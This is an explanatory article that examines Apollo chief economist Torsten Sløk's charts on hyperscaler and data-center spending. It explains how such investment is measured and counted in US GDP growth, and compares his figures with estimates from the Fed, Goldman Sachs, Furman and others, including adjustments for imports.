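# Torsten Sløk's charts on data-center spending and US economic growth

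## Who Sløk is and how investment enters US growth figures

Torsten Sløk is a partner and the chief economist at Apollo Global Management, a US investment firm with about $840 billion under management in mid-2025. He publishes a short daily note, the Daily Spark, usually built around a single chart. Since 2024 he has used a series of these notes to track spending on data centers, the buildings that house the servers used for cloud computing and artificial intelligence, and how much that spending contributes to US economic growth.

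Sløk joined Apollo in 2020. According to *Torsten Slok*, his profile on the firm's website, he had spent the previous 15 years on the "sell-side", the banks and brokers that write research for investors, and before that had worked at the OECD in Paris and at the IMF. The Big Picture's *MiB* (2025), the page for a podcast interview with him, names Deutsche Bank as his sell-side employer.

*The Daily Spark* comes out every day, including weekends, and most issues take under a minute to read. Sløk makes a claim, refers the reader to the chart and often ends with a sentence that begins "The bottom line is". In a single week of November 2026, Sløk (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, wrote not only about data centers but also about American retirement savings and about young adults in Italy and Spain who still live with their parents. Each chart has a source line but seldom a method, so the source line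 is usually the best clue to what the chart measures. Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) consists of four sentences, a chart and a credit to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the data service Macrobond and "Apollo Chief Economist". Sløk does not explain which series he added together. Apollo's *Data center investment added one percentage point to GDP growth* (2025), a chart from three months earlier, credits Bloomberg, which sells company accounts and analysts' forecasts, but not BEA. Occasionally Sløk explains a little more. His note of 19 November 2026 warns that its figures do not account for imports, and Apollo's *The contribution to GDP growth from AI is growing* (2026) has one line on an assumption about the spending of upper-income households.

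Apollo has a financial interest in data centers. Apollo (2025) announced on 6 August that its funds had agreed to buy a majority of Stream Data Centers, a Dallas company that develops and runs large data-center campuses. By then, the same funds had invested about $38 billion since 2022 in what the firm calls next-generation infrastructure, which also includes renewable energy. The purchase closed on 3 November, when Apollo (2025) repeated its plan to invest both through Stream and as a "capital partner" to other companies in the market. Lending may matter more to Apollo than owning. Its president, Jim Zelter, said in August 2025 that data centers would need $1.5 trillion of outside financing and that $800 billion of it could come from private credit, meaning loans from investment firms instead of banks, according to Reuters' *Apollo buys Stream Data Centers in bet on AI infrastructure boom*.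 Apollo therefore gains if investors believe that the build-out is large and important. This is a reason to check Sløk's figures, which others can do because much of the underlying data is public, but it is not evidence against them.

### Three kinds of data

"Data-center investment" can mean at least three different statistics, and they differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The biggest numbers come from companies' own reports of capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money they spend on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. US listed companies report it every quarter in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as purchases of property and equipment. Sløk adds it up for the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some charts, Oracle). Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and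 the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, describe this total as one of the main proxies for spending on AI infrastructure because it covers the whole data center, from land and building to servers and networking equipment. They also point out that the level is hard to interpret, because it includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out the data centers that hyperscalers increasingly lease from other owners.

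The filings also cover worldwide spending, which makes them harder to compare with US growth. The research organization Epoch AI uses 70% as a rough figure for the US share of hyperscaler capex. Microsoft said only that more than half of the roughly $80 billion it planned to spend on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year would go to the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). That fiscal year ended in June, so the company's annual figure does not line up with a calendar year of GDP either. Land is a smaller mismatch. A company that buys a field has spent money, but nothing has been produced, so the price of the field is not part of GDP.

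Company filings cover only quarters that are over. For later quarters, an economist has to rely on what the companies have announced or on the consensus, the average forecast of the financial analysts who follow them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Apollo expected hyperscaler capex of about $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Nearly all of that money was still unspent at the time. The percentage also compares the companies' worldwide spending with the output of the US alone.

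The Census Bureau's figure for data-center construction is much narrower. Each month the bureau estimates the value of the work done on site, regardless of when the project began or when the owner pays. According to the Census Bureau's *Definitions of Construction*, this includes materials, labor, architects' fees, the contractor's profit, wiring, air-conditioning and emergency backup power. It excludes land and "racks or servers in data centers". Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy put the cost of installing one modern rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of land, building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that, so on these numbers the Census figure covers at most a third of the cost of an AI data center. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* (2026) puts construction spending in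 January 2026 at just over $2.4 billion a month in 2021 prices, nearly three times the level of late 2022 but equivalent to only about $29 billion a year.

The construction series covers only data centers and only US sites. It also gives an early sign of investment, since the building has to be up before computers can be installed. Until 1 July 2024 the bureau reported data centers only as part of private office construction. Writing for the real-estate association NAIOP, the economist Ken Simonson showed that the combined figure hid opposite trends. Office construction as a whole fell by 1.7% between May 2023 and May 2024, but data centers rose by 69% while general and financial offices fell by 18%. Simonson also cautions that the bureau uses a formula to fill in missing contractors' reports and replaces the estimates later, sometimes with substantial revisions.

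The third statistic, private fixed investment, comes from the national accounts, which BEA compiles, and is the only one of the three that is a component of GDP. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) divides it into structures, equipment and "intellectual property products", mainly software and research. Spending on a data center is therefore spread over several lines. The World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025) counts the building and its power supply as structures, the servers and cooling systems as equipment, and the programs that run on the servers as software. Servers fall under computers and peripheral equipment, which is part of information processing equipment, a wider category that also includes communications equipment.

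BEA counts structures built in the United States, whoever owns them, so it excludes one that Google builds in Finland. It also counts equipment that businesses install in the United States, even if it was imported from Mexico or Taiwan. BEA treats more software as investment than companies do in their own accounts. It includes all purchases of long-lived software, even those the buyer books as a running cost, and the programs that firms write for their own use. Businesses spend roughly three times as much on software as on computer hardware, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, so a chart of "AI investment" that includes software covers much more spending than data centers alone.

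No line in the accounts is labeled AI or data centers. BEA sorts investment by type of product, so a receptionist's laptop falls in the same category as a rack of AI chips. To estimate data-center investment from that category, an economist has to make an assumption, for instance that everything above the old trend is AI, which may overstate the total. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may also leave some AI servers out of investment by misclassifying them as inputs that businesses use up in production.

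### From spending to growth

Gross domestic product is the value of everything a country produces in a period. BEA arrives at it by adding up who buys the output:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021) groups the last two items, exports and imports, as net exports. BEA subtracts imports because the items before them already include them. The subtraction does not mean that imports make a country poorer, although commentators often call them a "drag" on growth. If a company pays $100 million for servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and US GDP correctly stays the same, since no one in the United States built the servers. This subtraction is the import offset. The gross contribution of investment is its contribution before the offset, and the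 net contribution is what remains afterwards. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that the offset cancelled most of the boost from AI hardware in late 2025.

A contribution to growth is the part of GDP growth, in percentage points, that comes from the change in one kind of spending. A good approximation is:

contribution ≈ 100 × (spending this period − spending last period) ÷ GDP last period

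In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of 30,000, data-center investment rises from 300 to 400 in a year. The gross contribution to growth is 100 ÷ 30,000, or 0.33 percentage points. If 60 of the extra 100 went on imported servers, only 40 is domestic production, and the net contribution is 0.13 points. The next year, companies spend 400 again, on the same mix of domestic and foreign goods. That is still more than 1% of GDP, but the gross and net contributions to growth are both zero because spending has not changed. If companies cut spending to 350, the gross contribution is about −0.17 points, even though they are spending more than the original 300.

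The level of spending ("2% of GDP") and its contribution to growth ("one point of growth") are different measures, and neither can be calculated from the other alone. Sløk uses both. He also sometimes expresses the contribution as a share of total growth, which depends on how fast GDP is growing as well. In the invented economy, a contribution of 0.33 points is a sixth of growth when GDP rises by 2% and a third when it rises by 1%, so the share doubles even though data centers contribute the same amount. When GDP shrinks, as it did in the first quarter of 2025, the share is meaningless.

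The Bureau of Economic Analysis illustrates contributions to growth with the last quarter of 2003, when GDP grew 3.6% and consumer spending accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that. If consumer spending had not changed, GDP would have grown 1.4%. This calculation holds everything else fixed. The same calculation for data centers doesn't predict how much the economy would have grown without them, because some of the money, electricians and electricity would have gone elsewhere.

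The approximation above ignores prices. Growth figures are meant to show changes in quantity, and the exact formula in BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) is:

contribution = 100 × (p₁/P + p₀) × (q₁ − q₀) ÷ Σ (p₁/P + p₀) × q₀

Here q is a component's quantity and p its price, 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods, P is the ratio of the later general price level to the earlier one, and the denominator sums over all components of GDP. BEA values the change in a component's quantity at a blend of its old price and its new price adjusted for general inflation, then divides by the earlier period's total output valued the same way.

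This refinement would hardly matter for haircuts, but it can for computers, because statisticians count a faster chip at the same price as an increase in real investment. Real investment in computers has therefore grown faster than the dollars spent on them, while rising building costs have had the opposite effect on data-center construction, as Epoch AI notes. Calculations from unadjusted dollars tend to understate the contribution of servers to growth. Subtracting BEA's inflation-adjusted dollar levels from each other overstates it, and BEA warns against doing so because those levels give too much weight to goods with fast-growing output and sharply falling prices. The same series can therefore yield different contributions, which is one reason it is a nuisance that Sløk's charts don't state their method.

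### Annualized rates

BEA publishes most quarterly figures at annual rates. It multiplies a quarter's spending by four, and it reports growth as the rate that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a full year, with compounding. In BEA's example, GDP rose 0.99% between the third and fourth quarters of 2003, which is an annualized rate of 4.0% (1.0099 to the fourth power, minus one). Multiplying the quarterly growth rate by four is a close approximation only for small changes. A component that grows 5% in a quarter has an annualized growth rate of 21.6%, and annualizing is how investment in computers can show growth rates of 50 or 100% in a single quarter.

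Contributions scale up in the same way. If investment in the invented economy had jumped from 300 to 400, both at annual rates, within one quarter, its gross contribution to that quarter's annualized growth would have been about 1.3 points instead of 0.33. If investment then stayed at 400, its contribution would be zero in each of the next three quarters. Readers can therefore learn little about the year from a headline about one strong quarter, even if the headline is correct.

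Company filings instead report the actual amount for the quarter, without seasonal adjustment. Anyone who divides a quarter's capex by BEA's GDP has to multiply the capex by four first, or the share comes out at a quarter of its true size. Sløk uses more than one convention. In the November 2026 note, he adds up growth over three quarters without annualizing it, so the note's figures are not directly comparable with BEA's quarterly headline rates.

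## What the charts show

Sløk has measured data-center spending in two ways, first with construction data and later with company capex. Separate charts show how much the spending adds to growth.

### The size of the spending

*The Industrial Renaissance* (Sløk, Veith and colleagues, 2024), an Apollo chart book from December 2024, is mostly about factories and energy, but it includes a chart of the Census Bureau's figure for data-center construction spending from January 2014 to September 2024. The chart's scale ends at $30 billion. Spending kept rising after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in 2022, which the chart's title attributes to "positive effects of fiscal policy dominating negative effects of Fed hikes".

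They used the same title for two charts of factory construction, where it fits better. One chart marks the CHIPS Act, the Inflation Reduction Act and the infrastructure law, which subsidize chip plants, clean energy and public works. None of the three laws is mainly about data centers. Sløk later seems to have preferred another explanation. In charts that Apollo published on 22 October 2025, he compared office and data-center construction, again using Census data, under a title about their "different interest rate sensitivity".

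By early 2026 Sløk was using company capex, and the figures were more than 20 times as large as those in the construction chart. *Putting the total amount of hyperscaler capex into perspective*, a February chart book (Sløk, Shah and Galwankar, 2026), uses a forecast from the data firm FactSet that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. Much of the increase comes from the change of measure, since capex also includes servers and counts spending worldwide.

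Most of the book consists of comparisons. The $646 billion is close to Sweden's GDP ($662 billion) and to the growth in US bank loans in 2025 ($711 billion). It is about three times US manufacturing investment ($218 billion) but well below defense spending ($917 billion). In the accompanying Apollo note, *How Much Is $646 Billion?*, Sløk calls the amount "enormous".

Some of these comparisons mix different kinds of quantities. Sløk compares the $646 billion, a whole year's spending, with the annual increase in consumer spending, which is around $1 trillion. The fair comparison would be between that increase and the increase in capex. He also compares the $646 billion with the value of the Belgian, Danish and Indonesian stock markets, which is the price of assets at one moment.

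A more serious problem with the 2% figure is that Sløk divides five companies' worldwide spending by US GDP, which overstates their spending in the United States as a share of the economy. If Epoch AI's rough estimate that 70% of the money is spent in the United States is right, the $646 billion falls to about $450 billion and the 2% to 1.4%. The companies' capital spending also includes Amazon's warehouses and delivery vehicles, but excludes leased data centers and those of AI companies outside the five. The 2% is best understood as a comparison of five companies' global investment with the size of the US economy.

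The economics newsletter The Overshoot did the same division for the first quarter of 2026 and also got about 2%, up from 1% a year earlier. It called the capex "equivalent to" that share of US output, which is accurate because it doesn't imply that all of the money was spent in the country. The trend is more reliable than the level, because if the US share of the spending has stayed about the same, spending in the United States has also doubled relative to GDP. The same reasoning applies to another chart in the February book, which shows that hyperscaler capex has doubled as a share of US private domestic investment since 2023.

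Sløk and colleagues also compared the hyperscalers with ten companies from the dot-com boom, which they call telecom companies. The ten include Cisco, which made network equipment, as well as Nokia, which is Finnish, and Nortel, which was Canadian, so their line on the chart includes foreign spending, as the hyperscalers' line does. The chart matches 1996 with 2021, so 2026 lines up with 2001, the year after the dot-com crash began. The data don't require that pairing, so the alignment alone isn't evidence that a similar crash is coming.

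Within eight months the February forecast was far too low. Sløk, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a chart book from October 2026, compared Bloomberg's current estimates with the consensus of September 2025:

| Capex, $ billion | 2026, as forecast in Sept. 2025 | 2026, as forecast in Oct. 2026 | 2027, as forecast in Sept. 2025 | 2027, as forecast in Oct. 2026 |
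|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 137 | 262 | 140 | 296 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 96 | 278 | 103 | 335 |
| Meta | 103 | 180 | 107 | 210 |
| Microsoft | 91 | 116 | 98 | 194 |
| Oracle | 38 | 56 | 47 | 96 |
| Total | 465 | 892 | 495 | 1,131 |

Sløk and his co-authors wrote that expectations for 2027 had doubled in 12 months, which slightly understates the increase. The forecast for Alphabet's 2026 spending nearly tripled. Calculated as in the February book, 2026 capex is now almost 2.8% of GDP instead of 2%. If 70% of it is spent in the United States, that portion is about 1.9% of GDP.

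The new forecasts also imply a much larger contribution to growth, which depends on how much spending changes from year to year. In September 2025 analysts expected capex to rise by $30 billion between 2026 and 2027, which would have added almost nothing to growth. They now expect a rise of $239 billion, which is roughly 0.7% of US GDP, or 0.5% if 70% of the spending is in the US, before subtracting imports.

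The February and October totals come from different suppliers, FactSet and Bloomberg, and a change of supplier can alter the figures in Sløk's charts. The December 2024 book counts 5,381 data centers in the United States, and the October 2026 book counts 4,767. Data-center construction was booming between the two books, and the later count is lower only because it comes from a different database.

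The October book also compares AI with earlier building booms by average annual investment as a share of GDP. Railroads rank first at 2.3% (1865–1890), and the AI buildout ranks second at 1.9% (2022–2029). Telecom and fiber (1996–2003) and highways (1956–1973) are both at 1.1%, canals at 0.8% and electrification at 0.5%. Sløk and his co-authors call AI capex "significant" compared with these earlier booms.

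A note under the chart explains that it uses hyperscaler capex as a share of US GDP to represent AI spending, so the 1.9% has the same problem as the 2%. If 70% of the spending were in the US, the figure would be about 1.3%, only slightly above telecom and highways. The average also includes projections for three future years and counts everything the five companies spent in 2022 as AI spending, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

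Railroad investment averaged 2.3% of GDP over 26 years, while the AI figure covers eight years. The annual shares add up to about 60% of a year's GDP for the railroads and 15% for AI. The chart therefore supports the claim that AI spending is unusually intense, but it doesn't show that the AI buildout is already nearly as big as the railroads.

### The contribution to growth

On 28 May 2025, Apollo published a chart in which Sløk estimated that data-center investment contributed one percentage point to US economic growth in the first quarter of 2025. He credited Bloomberg and Macrobond but did not list the categories he counted.

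GDP barely moved that quarter. The New York Fed's *Contribution to Change in GDP (1)* (2025), dated 30 April, shows consumer spending adding 1.2 points at an annual rate and investment, including inventories, adding 3.6. Net exports subtracted 4.8 points and government 0.2, so GDP shrank slightly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised the figures. According to its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the September 2026 update reopened every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026. The Axios report *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts the quarter's growth as now 0.1%, so one point would be ten times that growth.

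The New York Fed's *Contribution to Change in GDP (2)* (2025) shows all fixed investment adding 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth that quarter. If data centers accounted for one of those points, all other fixed investment added a combined 0.3. That is possible, because some kinds of investment may have fallen while others rose.

Company capex is harder to reconcile with the chart. The Overshoot puts total capex for the five big cloud companies in that quarter at just under $80 billion. To add one percentage point to annualized growth, capex would have had to rise by nearly $20 billion, a quarter of that total, in three months. To add one point to unannualized growth, practically all of the $80 billion would have had to be new spending.

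There are at least two other explanations, and the chart doesn't show which explanation is correct. Hyperscaler capex was about 1% of GDP in that quarter, so Sløk may have shown spending as a share of GDP under a title about growth. Bloomberg also redistributes official statistics, so he may instead have used the contribution to growth of a broad BEA category, such as information processing equipment.

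The next chart, from 18 August 2025, uses BEA data. Sløk wrote that data centers had contributed as much to growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending, which makes up 70% of GDP and is usually the main driver. In the note, Apollo uses "data center investments" and "data center construction" for the same thing. The chart's title, *Contribution to GDP from consumer spending and data center investments*, leaves out the word "growth". Taken literally, it would compare consumer spending, at 70% of GDP, with data-center investment, at a percent or two.

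Sløk doesn't say which categories of spending he counted, but he must have included equipment, and perhaps software too. Data-center construction alone, as the Census Bureau measures it, was running at only about $29 billion a year in early 2026, or 0.1% of GDP. Even if all of that spending had been new in the first half of 2025, it would have added about 0.2 points to annualized growth, far less than consumer spending usually adds.

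The finding also partly reflects a change in consumer spending. Sløk notes that its contribution to growth had been falling while the contribution from data centers rose. Consumer spending is so large that a small slowdown greatly reduces its contribution, so the two contributions could become equal even with data-center spending still far smaller than consumer spending.

On 22 October 2025 Sløk went further with a chart titled "Basically no growth in corporate capex outside of AI". Apollo again credits BEA and Macrobond. BEA doesn't report AI investment separately, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of investment Sløk counted as AI. If he counted all computers and software, the non-AI category excludes ordinary office technology, which would tend to make other investment look flatter when technology spending is growing quickly. The chart also can't show whether other investment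 was weak because data centers crowded it out or for other reasons.

The most recent of these charts is "AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth". Sløk calculates that real GDP grew by about 2% in total "over the last three quarters" and that AI investment accounted for about 1.3 percentage points of that. He doesn't name the quarters, but he published the note on 19 November 2026, three weeks after BEA's first estimate for the third quarter, so they are the first three quarters of 2026.

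The growth figures confirm this. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) gives annualized growth of 2.5% for the first quarter and 2.2% for the second. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 3.4% for the third, or 0.8% without annualizing. The economy grew by 2.0% in total over these three quarters. Over the three quarters starting with the last quarter of 2025, when annualized growth was only 0.2%, it grew by about 1.2%.

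Sløk's cumulative 1.3 points come to about 1.7 points of 2.7% growth when converted to an annual rate, which BEA uses for its headline figures. The share stays at about 65% because the conversion raises both numbers in proportion. The 1.0 in the May 2025 chart and the 1.3 in this one can't be compared directly, because the charts cover periods of different length and may count different things.

This time Sløk gives some idea of the categories, saying the growth was "led by software and computers". Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the third quarter investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualized rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Businesses spend about three times as much on software as on computer hardware, so software's slower growth still adds roughly three-quarters as much to GDP. A good deal of the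 1.3 points may therefore have little to do with data centers. Even so, Sløk ends by saying that any forecast for stocks and credit in 2027 depends on the "AI data center buildout".

Sløk says the boost to growth is "likely somewhat smaller" once imports are subtracted. James Hamilton, who writes for the blog Econbrowser, also called the net contribution in the third quarter "more modest", because much of the AI spending went to imports.

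Sløk's conclusion that AI is "the number one source of growth" for the US economy is hard to reconcile with the data he had. According to Rainey, consumer spending grew at an annualized 3.8% in the third quarter and about as fast in the second. Because consumer spending makes up 70% of GDP, it added about 1.3 percentage points to growth over those two quarters, as much as AI added in all three. AI could rank first only if consumer spending fell in the first quarter, or if Sløk split consumer spending into smaller parts, such as goods and services, and ranked each separately.

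By the same numbers, AI and consumer spending together come to about 130% of growth, even assuming consumer spending was flat in the first quarter. Gross contributions, including the 65%, can add up to more than 100% because imports and shrinking sectors, such as housing, subtract from the total.

Six days after the note, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which lifts the cumulative figure to about 2.2%. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the revision mainly to investment and consumer spending, and Brown links the investment part to the AI buildout and software, so AI's contribution has probably risen too. If it were still 1.3 points, AI's share would fall to 58%. For the share to stay at 65%, about two-thirds of the revision would have to be AI investment.

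## How other economists measured the same effect

On 30 July 2025, nearly three weeks before Sløk published his chart with a similar comparison, the research firm Renaissance Macro wrote on X that "AI capex" had so far that year added more to GDP growth than consumer spending. *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) includes the post, which defines AI capex as information processing equipment plus software.

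On 27 September, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the same two categories made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). GDP shrank at a 0.6% annual rate in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second, or about 1.6% for the half-year, so Furman's 92% is roughly 1.5 percentage points.

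Other estimates from the time were lower, even before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues cite J.P. Morgan's estimate of 1.1 points and the research firm Evercore ISI's estimate of 70% of growth. In their own table, Furman's two categories together grew at annualized rates of 36% and then 20% in the two quarters. Since the categories make up 4% of GDP, that adds about 1.1 points, or around 70% of growth. Furman's 92% therefore looks high, although data revisions may explain some of the gap. The latest growth figures in Brown, 0.1% and 4% for the two quarters, average about 2% for the half-year, and a contribution of 1.5 points would be less than three-quarters of that.

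The two categories behind these numbers are much wider than data centers and include even photocopiers and medical instruments, but Fortune attributed the numbers to data centers in its headlines. Fortune also had to clarify the headline of its August article, because data-center spending had overtaken consumer spending only in its contribution to growth.

Both Fortune articles mention Sløk, but neither uses his growth figures. The August article cites his research on the stock-market value of AI companies and says he did this "without wading into the data center capex question", although he had published his one-point estimate in May. The October article quotes him on economists' wrong forecasts. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, February 2026) gives Apollo's figure of $646 billion, or 2% of GDP, right after another firm's estimate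 of AI's contribution to growth, so a reader could easily take the 2% for two percentage points of growth. None of this coverage shows that Sløk influenced Furman or Renaissance Macro, or that either influenced him. All three could have started from the same public tables.

### Subtracting imports

Goldman Sachs warned in September 2025 that much of the surge in investment came from imports. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's analysts also suspected companies of buying early to avoid higher tariffs.

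For the first three quarters of 2025, Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted technology imports from investment in information processing equipment and software. Computer imports jumped 236% in the first quarter, apparently at an annual rate, and the servers came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Even Nvidia's chips are imported, because foreign plants make them and often build them into servers.

The subtraction reduced the first-quarter contribution from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that the net contribution averaged around 20% of growth, but their rounded figures average 0.37 points, which is closer to 15% of the 2.5% growth.

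Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, got a similar result for the same three quarters. In Edwards, its analyst Oliver Allen attributes 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth to "AI-related sectors" but doesn't say whether he subtracted imports. He probably did, since the estimates for this period that don't subtract them are more than twice as high.

After imports are subtracted from the technology figures, consumer spending again clearly contributes more to growth than technology does. It added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the three quarters, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. This comparison slightly understates technology's relative contribution, because the consumer figures still include imported phones and clothes. Before any imports are subtracted, the two contributions were nearly equal in the first half of 2025.

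The Federal Reserve Board note by Soto and colleagues uses a slightly different set of categories. It counts software, computers, data-center construction and power facilities, but leaves out communications equipment, because that category includes things like mobile phones and broadcasting gear. The note's best-known result is that AI-related spending added 0.73 points to annualized growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. This is the net figure. Soto and colleagues give the components, which add up to 1.18 points before the subtraction of 0.45 for net computer imports:

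| Points of annualized growth | Software | Computers | Data-center and power construction | Gross | Net computer imports | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

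Imports offset half of the gross contribution in one quarter, almost none of it in the next two, and four-fifths in the fourth. Timing may explain part of this variation. Imported servers stored in a warehouse count as imports immediately but as fixed investment only once installed. An average over several quarters is therefore more reliable. For 2025, the average contribution was 0.8 points gross and 0.5 net.

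Data-center construction added only 0.03 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, even though this dataset puts it at an annual rate of $56 billion in January, well above the inflation-adjusted figure from Our World in Data. Software contributes much more, and excluding it lowers the net contribution to about 0.2 points, both on average in 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026. The figure without software is probably the best guide in the note to what data centers themselves added.

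Soto and colleagues may subtract too little. The trade data do not separate computers for businesses from computers for consumers, so they scale computer imports by a weight:

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

The note calculates the weight from imports of all such goods, and does the same for exports. But servers are almost always capital goods, so a weight based on trade in general probably removes too many of them. It also subtracts only computers and parts. According to Axios, Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that AI-related products were 23% of US imports in 2025, and about half of these were computer hardware. The rest includes networking, electrical and cooling equipment.

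Goldman Sachs estimated a much smaller effect. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 and complained of "a lot of misreporting", according to Tom's Hardware. His colleague Joseph Briggs told the Washington Post that the idea of an economy dependent on AI spending was "an intuitive story", which may have kept people from looking more closely, Futurism reported. The bank expected AI investment to add a net 0.1 to 0.2 points to growth in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

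Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disagrees with Goldman. It estimates that AI investment added 0.4 points in 2025 by the official measure, and would have added 0.6 if BEA measured it fully. Carpinelli and colleagues describe one way undermeasurement can happen. When a US company designs a chip that a foreign plant makes, part of the price is the US company's profit. If the statistics record the full price as an import but miss the corresponding export of services, they understate US production.

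Menzie Chinn, an economist who writes for Econbrowser, reached a result closer to Goldman's. His *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that the effect "seems like a wash" except in the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) again finds that the two roughly cancel out in the third quarter of 2026, even after the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of AI-related investment. Unlike the Fed economists, Chinn subtracts semiconductor imports and doesn't scale the imports down.

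In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley (2026) of the bank ING finds a much smaller offset from imports. Information processing equipment, software and data-center construction together account for 50% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and computers and software alone account for 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips from this narrower measure leaves 36%. Knightley subtracts exports from imports, and he adjusts for the surge in chip prices so that higher prices alone don't count as more imported equipment. Measuring over a full year also smooths out the quarterly swings.

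Klein (2026) finds in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* that the rise in capex at the five big cloud companies appears to have contributed about one percentage point of the 6% growth in nominal GDP over the year to early 2026. But Klein warns that company figures are hard to line up with BEA's and that it is "far less clear" how much the investment adds to growth.

### Growth without the boom

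Even a perfect net figure would not show how fast the economy would have grown without AI, as Furman himself pointed out. He argued that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other sectors would have grown more. In "very rough terms", he thought this extra growth might have replaced about half of what AI added. On his numbers, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been a little over 0.8% instead of 0.1%. His estimate of half applies to a gross figure, so it can't simply be applied to an estimate that already excludes imports.

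Some evidence suggests that AI is crowding out other investment. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers, and notes that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices also rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, making equipment more expensive for other buyers. Many people blame AI spending for most of the past year's one-point rise in the ten-year Treasury rate, but Baker thinks investors may instead expect tighter Federal Reserve policy.

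Falling investment elsewhere doesn't prove crowding out, however, because some of it would have fallen even if AI companies had spent less. Knightley writes that technology has "effectively cannibalised" other business investment, but he also attributes the decline in technology construction outside data centers to the end of the CHIPS Act boom.

Knightley estimates that gains in household financial wealth since the release of ChatGPT have raised consumer spending by an amount equal to about 0.44% of GDP. That is a level of spending, not a contribution to one year's growth, and it reflects all gains in financial wealth, not just those from AI stocks. But to the extent that AI caused the gains, consumer spending would have been weaker without the boom, and calculations that count only investment leave this effect out.

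S&P Global economists Panday and Gruenwald estimated how large GDP would have been if spending on data centers, power construction, information processing equipment, software and research had stayed on its 2011–2022 trend. They found that actual GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5% larger. If that gap arose after 2022, it equals around 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Their method excludes technology spending that companies would probably have done anyway, but it doesn't account for the extra growth elsewhere that Furman had in mind.

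In the Fed economists' data, software added an average of 0.3 points to growth in 2025. The trend matters because software had added just as much in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out. The average contribution of computers rose from about zero in 2022 to more than 0.4 points in 2025, which makes the growth in computers much easier to attribute to AI than the growth in software. Epoch AI applies the trend method only to computers, counts data-center construction in full and leaves out software. Its result is a share of GDP, not of growth.

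### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Gross or net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Macro | 2025 to 30 July | Information processing equipment, software | Gross | More than consumer spending |
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Same | Gross | 92% of growth |
| Panday and Gruenwald | First half of 2025 | Same, plus research, data-center and power construction | Gross | 80% of growth in private domestic demand |
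| Panday and Gruenwald | Q2 2025, against trend | Same | Not stated | GDP 0.5% larger |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | Q1–Q3 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Net | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Pantheon | Q1–Q3 2025 | "AI-related sectors" | Not stated | 0.3 points of 2.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Net | "Basically zero" |
| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment | Net | 0.4 points, or 0.6 corrected |
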